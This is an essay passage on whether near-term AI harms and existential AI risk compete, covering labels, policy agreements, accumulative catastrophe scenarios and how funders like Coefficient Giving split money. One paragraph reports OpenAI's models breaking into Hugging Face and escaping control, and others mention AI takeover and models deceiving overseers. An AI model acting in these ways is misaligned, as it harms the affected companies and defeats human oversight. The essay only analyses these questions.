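Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) argue in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* that the labels "near-term" and "long-term" cause some of the disagreement because they conflate four different distinctions.

| Distinction | What it separates | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Today's AI from much more advanced systems | Biased software that sorts job applications needs only today's AI |
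| Impacts | Effects on society now from effects much later | Face recognition could help to build a police state that lasts for generations |
| Certainty | Well-understood problems from speculative ones | Journalists have documented racial bias in software used for parole decisions |
| Extremity | Harms of any size from very large ones | A plague that someone designed with AI's help could kill billions |

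These distinctions are matters of degree, and a problem can be near-term by one and long-term by another. Face recognition already exists, but its worst effects might be decades away. Paul Christiano warns of an AI takeover, an extreme harm involving very advanced systems, yet he thinks it could happen within three years.

Confusing these scales leads people to argue past each other. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni responded to Bostrom's warnings about superintelligence by citing a survey that suggested experts did not expect it soon. But Bostrom's argument did not depend on it arriving soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the two disagreed about whether anyone could yet do useful work on the danger.

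Prunkl and Whittlestone also ask whether the injustices of today's algorithms could have very long-lasting effects on inequality. These effects could easily last for decades, but a longtermist would want a reason to expect them to last for thousands of years. It is hard to think of one unless the injustice becomes part of a regime that nobody can remove.

Sorting risks into near-term and long-term can also hide those in between. University of Cambridge's *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond ‘near-term’ and ‘long-term’* recommends studying the period 5 to 15 years ahead, which is close enough to predict from current research but far enough away that people can still change course. If Christiano is right, this advice now looks dated, because the most extreme danger could arrive before that period begins.

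### Agreeing on policies without agreeing on reasons

Clearer labels would not end every disagreement, since some people do put the living first. Stix and Maas (2021) suggest in *Bridging the Gap* that the two sides can still cooperate through what legal scholars call an incompletely theorized agreement, in which people adopt a policy without agreeing on why it is right. They say such agreements helped make the Universal Declaration of Human Rights possible, and recommend them when a problem is urgent and the argument about principles is unlikely to end soon.

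They propose four subjects for AI: research that others could misuse, military systems, disinformation, and tools for watching and steering people. A privacy campaigner objects to mass surveillance because of what it does to people today, while a longtermist may object because a regime could use it to keep its values in force forever. Both can support the same limits on surveillance without settling which reason is better.

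Stix and Maas also argue that divided experts lose influence. In the early 2000s, nanotechnologists may have lost a chance to shape policy because they quarrelled in public. Scientists who opposed missile defences in the 1950s and 1960s agreed on concrete goals and helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty limiting them. These cases are hand-picked and differ in many other ways, so they show that unity can help but not how much.

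Stix and Maas recognize that such an agreement can fail in several ways. It may break down when the technology changes, because nobody worked out how far it extended. It may also end a debate that would have led both sides to a better policy. Or it may be empty, since almost anyone can endorse "responsible AI development" without committing to anything specific, such as the particular safety tests a certificate could require of a company.

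People who support the same programme for different reasons can still disagree a great deal about how much to spend on it. Suppose two people both support a $1 billion programme to detect new diseases. One counts only people alive today, and would stop adding money once the next dollar could save more lives through bednets. The other also counts the 10²⁴ people they expect to live in the future, and would keep adding money long after that point.

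### How present harms could add up

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, goes further and argues that some present harms could themselves lead to an existential catastrophe. Most writers imagine a decisive event, such as a superintelligent machine seizing control. Kasirzadeh adds an "accumulative" route, in which smaller harms weaken society until a shock that it could once have survived brings it down. One such path, set in 2040, runs roughly as follows:

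1. Fake videos and personalized propaganda spread until people no longer agree on basic facts or trust official information.
2. Criminals take over badly secured household devices and link them into networks that can attack power grids.
3. Automation removes nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and trading software makes financial markets less stable.
4. An AI-driven cyberattack blacks out parts of three continents. Markets collapse and riots follow.
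5. Distrust prevents governments from restoring order or helping one another. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilization may never recover.

None of the earlier harms would destroy civilization by itself, but they matter because they interact. For instance, distrust does the most damage after the blackout, when people have to follow instructions and share supplies.

The last step is the weakest. Past civilizations have collapsed without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that today's world is far more tightly connected, as the rapid spread of COVID-19 showed. This explains how a crisis could reach everywhere, but not why survivors could never rebuild, and the world did recover from COVID-19. The scenario is therefore better evidence of a catastrophic risk than of an existential one. Kasirzadeh allows for this weaker reading, which would be enough for someone who cares about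 people alive today but not for a longtermist who cares mainly about permanent losses.

In a more modest version of the idea, present harms only have to make the collapse more likely. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) uses Toby Ord's term "existential risk factor" for anything that makes an existential catastrophe more likely or leaves people less able to respond. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI in the coming century at one in ten. If convincing fake videos slowed governments' responses and so raised that risk by a tenth, it would go from 10% to 11%. Nobody has measured any such effect, but a longtermist who suspected one would have a strong reason to work on disinformation.

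Neither version covers every present harm. Kasirzadeh says that not all social risks have existential implications, and malaria is not on the path to existential catastrophe. It would also be a mistake to rest the case against biased hiring software on its contribution to a future collapse, because an applicant it wrongly rejects has a complaint today whether or not that collapse happens.

### Two programmes, feature by feature

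Whether a programme serves both aims depends on its details. The table divides the parts of two programmes by whom they mainly help.

| Programme | Helps with both | Mainly present harms | Mainly the worst catastrophes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease surveillance | Laboratories, trained staff, fast reports of strange illnesses | Malaria counts that show where to send nets | Searches for engineered germs that no test yet covers |
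| AI testing and incident reports | A duty to report, access to a company's records, protection for staff who speak up | Error rates by race or sex | Tests of whether a model deceives its overseers or could help to make a weapon |

Much of disease surveillance serves both present and far-future needs. The technician who identifies this year's cholera could also notice the first cases of a new plague. Regular use also keeps the system working, since a network reserved for the worst pandemic in history would probably lose its staff and funding before that pandemic arrived.

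But a network designed for one purpose would look different from one designed for the other. A health ministry fighting malaria needs cheap tests in the rural districts where most child deaths from the disease occur. To catch a new pandemic early, it might put its equipment in airports and large cities and look for any suspicious genetic material instead of testing for known germs. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) lists this kind of detection in its plan against engineered plagues, along with protective masks, safer buildings and rapid medical treatments. The same equipment would help against a new natural virus but add little against malaria, which clinics already know how to diagnose.

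One recent programme includes both aims. The OpenAI Foundation, the charity that owns about a quarter of OpenAI, said in March 2026 that it would spend at least $1 billion that year. According to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026), its work on "AI resilience" covers natural outbreaks, biological threats that AI makes possible, and the safety of young people who use AI. These were plans, so how much they help with either aim will depend on the grants. The foundation gave away only about $7.6 million in 2024.

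The break-in at Hugging Face shows how one investigation can serve both aims. OpenAI's models harmed a real company and gave researchers evidence about how AI systems escape control. OpenAI brought in two outside groups to investigate. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that one was Redwood Research, a nonprofit with a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. An investigator with access to the records can help the victim and warn everyone else. But OpenAI chose its own investigators, and a company with more to hide might not choose any.

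A law can remove that choice by covering some of the concerns of both groups. Since August 2025 the European Union's AI Act has required companies to report serious incidents involving the most powerful general-purpose models. Under the Act, serious incidents include deaths, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights.

Some technical research also helps with both. A Future of Life Institute article (2018) gives the examples of interpretability, which means working out what happens inside a model, and the study of inputs designed to fool a model. If engineers could see why a model rejected a job applicant, they might also be able to see whether a more powerful model was hiding something.

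The two aims conflict over who should see the test results. People who suspect that software discriminates against them need published data, but publishing exactly how a model could help someone make a pathogen might be dangerous. The aims also conflict over which systems to test. A rule that covers only the largest models misses small programs that sort job applications. Governor Newsom objected to California's SB 1047 partly because it would have covered only the largest models.

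Kasirzadeh suggests combining central oversight of the most advanced AI with a network of regulators who each watch one part of society and share what they find. This would cover both kinds of danger, but it would also need two kinds of expert, and a government with money for only one would still have to choose between them.

### Why the best choice for one aim is rarely best for both

Gregory Lewis's essay *Beware surprising and suspicious convergence* begins with Oliver, who argues that giving to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. When Eleanor says she cares mainly about human welfare, Oliver replies that the opera is the best way to promote that too. Eleanor should be suspicious, because the opera would have to promote human welfare better than every health charity, even though it was not designed to do so.

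Lewis accepts that many good things go together. People who run fast also tend to throw far, but the best sprinter is very unlikely to be the best discus thrower. One reason is that elite athletes train for one event at the expense of the other. Another is luck, since thousands of people are nearly as fast as the best sprinter, and at least one of them probably throws better.

Similarly, in public policy, replacing a coal power station with a gas one reduces both carbon emissions and air pollution. But removing sulphur from diesel fuel might clean the air far more effectively, even though it does little for the climate.

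Lewis mainly criticizes people who come to accept that the far future matters most and then decide that the charity they already supported, such as one fighting poverty, is also the best for the far future. He admits to having made this argument himself. The coincidence is a reason to look for bias, but such people might still be right. The coincidence is less surprising when there are only a few options, as when a legislator has to choose between two bills.

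The same suspicion should apply to longtermists who say their favourite project is also the best way to help people alive today. Greaves and MacAskill's pandemic programme, for example, could be well worth a government's money and still save far fewer living people per dollar than nets do. Lewis thinks that work that is best for one cause will usually be "pretty good" for others, and that people in different fields should therefore support one another.

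People who think both kinds of work are "pretty good" can respect each other, but they must still choose how to use a resource that can be used only once. By GiveWell's cost estimate, a donor with $10,000 can expect to prevent two or three deaths from malaria. By Greaves and MacAskill's figures, the same amount spent on AI safety research has about a one-in-ten-billion chance of preventing a catastrophe as bad as extinction. Splitting the gift evenly would halve both effects. A small donor who only wants to do the most good has no reason to split it, since $10,000 is too little to change how much the next dollar achieves for either cause.

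Careers raise the same difficulty. A 2018 Future of Life Institute article argued that there was little competition for money or talent, partly because someone who cares about social justice is more likely to choose to work on algorithmic bias than on superintelligence. That is probably true of people who have already made up their minds, but a student who cares about both cannot spend the same five years learning to audit hiring software and working on runaway AI. Legislators' time is limited too, although nobody has measured how much of it one subject has taken from the other.

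### How one large funder divides its money

A funder with billions of dollars has a better reason to support both causes, because each extra dollar does less good once the best projects have enough money. Coefficient Giving, which mainly distributes the money of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, tries to divide its spending so that the last dollar does about as much good in every programme. If the last dollar did more good in one programme than another, moving some money there would achieve more with the same budget.

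Comparing grants works fairly well within global health, where Coefficient Giving uses a common measure. Its *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) requires at least one year of healthy life for every $100, a standard half as demanding as before. But there is no agreed way to convert a year of healthy life into a lower risk of extinction, because the answer depends on how many future people one expects and how much one trusts tiny probabilities. Coefficient Giving spreads its money across different moral outlooks, and its chief executive, Alexander Berger, writes in the Coefficient Giving letter that it still faces some "zero-sum budget decisions across worldviews and funds".

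| Period | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | All giving | Over $1 billion |
| 2025 | Global health and wellbeing, including farm animals | Over $400 million |
| 2025 | Technical AI safety research | $157 million |
| 2026 | GiveWell's recommendations | $1 billion |
| 2027 | GiveWell's main recommendations | $1.5 billion |
| 2027–2028 | GiveWell's extra work on malaria | $2 billion |

The figure for global health and wellbeing, from Coefficient Giving's *Cool Things Our Global Health & Wellbeing Grantees Accomplished in 2025* (2026), is about 40% of the year's giving. Technical AI safety received about 15%, which is more than the $46 million it received in 2024. Coefficient Giving also funds AI policy and work on pandemics, so its total spending on catastrophes is higher.

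Coefficient Giving first planned to give GiveWell $175 million in 2026, which it expected to be a little over a tenth of its giving that year, according to GiveWell. In July it raised the sum to $1 billion and called this a one-off surge. On 30 November it promised another $3.5 billion, which Reid (2026) announced in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*. The three-year total is $4.5 billion.

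Coefficient Giving increased both kinds of spending, so these figures count against the simple story that fear of AI takes money away from malaria. Its beliefs about AI were also one reason to spend the health money sooner. If advanced AI goes well, the world may become so much richer that fewer people will need this kind of help later, but children still need bed nets in 2026.

In a forum post, Eric Dalva argues that the decision to give more to GiveWell is a bad one because, under a wide range of beliefs, donations to AI, biosecurity and several other causes would do much more good over ten years. This follows almost automatically for someone with a large enough estimate of the future population. But Coefficient Giving is limited by more than money. Berger warned in March that its AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026, because finding and building good organizations takes staff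 time.

Both causes increasingly depend on the AI industry. According to Stan, Berger expects new AI fortunes to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, but only if Anthropic and OpenAI go public as planned. Coefficient Giving also expects its future health funding to depend on the price of some very volatile assets. In October it promised to give the Against Malaria Foundation any shares it receives from investing in AI and biosecurity companies. Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) explains that this should keep Coefficient Giving's work on AI policy independent of the companies' profits. The charity will not receive any cash for some time.

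### Who should decide?

Reid, who leads Coefficient Giving's work on global health, writes that the main reason for the latest increase was Tuna and Moskovitz's wish to spend faster. Careful estimates did not settle the timing. The two are giving away their own money, and the largest share so far has gone to global health, according to Forbes India's *Change agents*. But because so much depends on two people, a change in their views could move more money than years of argument among philosophers.

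Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp object to this kind of concentration in *Democratising Risk* (2021), a paper about the study of existential risk. They consider the subject vital but argue that its most influential researchers share a "techno-utopian" outlook that most people do not hold, combining strong longtermism with high hopes for technology. They think it is undemocratic for a small group with unusual values to shape decisions about dangers that everyone faces. They recommend separating the study of how catastrophes happen from the question of how bad extinction would be, involving a wider range of people, and making policy advice more democratic.

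Separating the two questions would help with some of the choices above. An engineer can estimate whether a detection system would catch a new virus without having a view about the year 100,000. But someone still has to decide how much the answer is worth, which engineering cannot settle.

Longtermists can reply that a vote would leave out the people with the most at stake, because the unborn can't vote. This is a real problem with democracy and a good reason to appoint someone to speak for future people, as Wales has done, but a much weaker reason to let wealthy donors do so. The Congolese children who need nets have no vote in American foundations or elections either, so a fair process would have to include them too.

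Shulman and Thornley propose that governments spend no more on preventing catastrophes than their citizens would willingly pay. For public money, this answers much of Cremer and Kemp's objection, but it does not cover private foundations. The case for giving the public a say in what foundations fund is stronger for some gifts than for others. Families can refuse bed nets that a donor buys, but a donor who pays for a campaign to change the law on AI is trying to bind millions of people who may not share the donor's view of the future.
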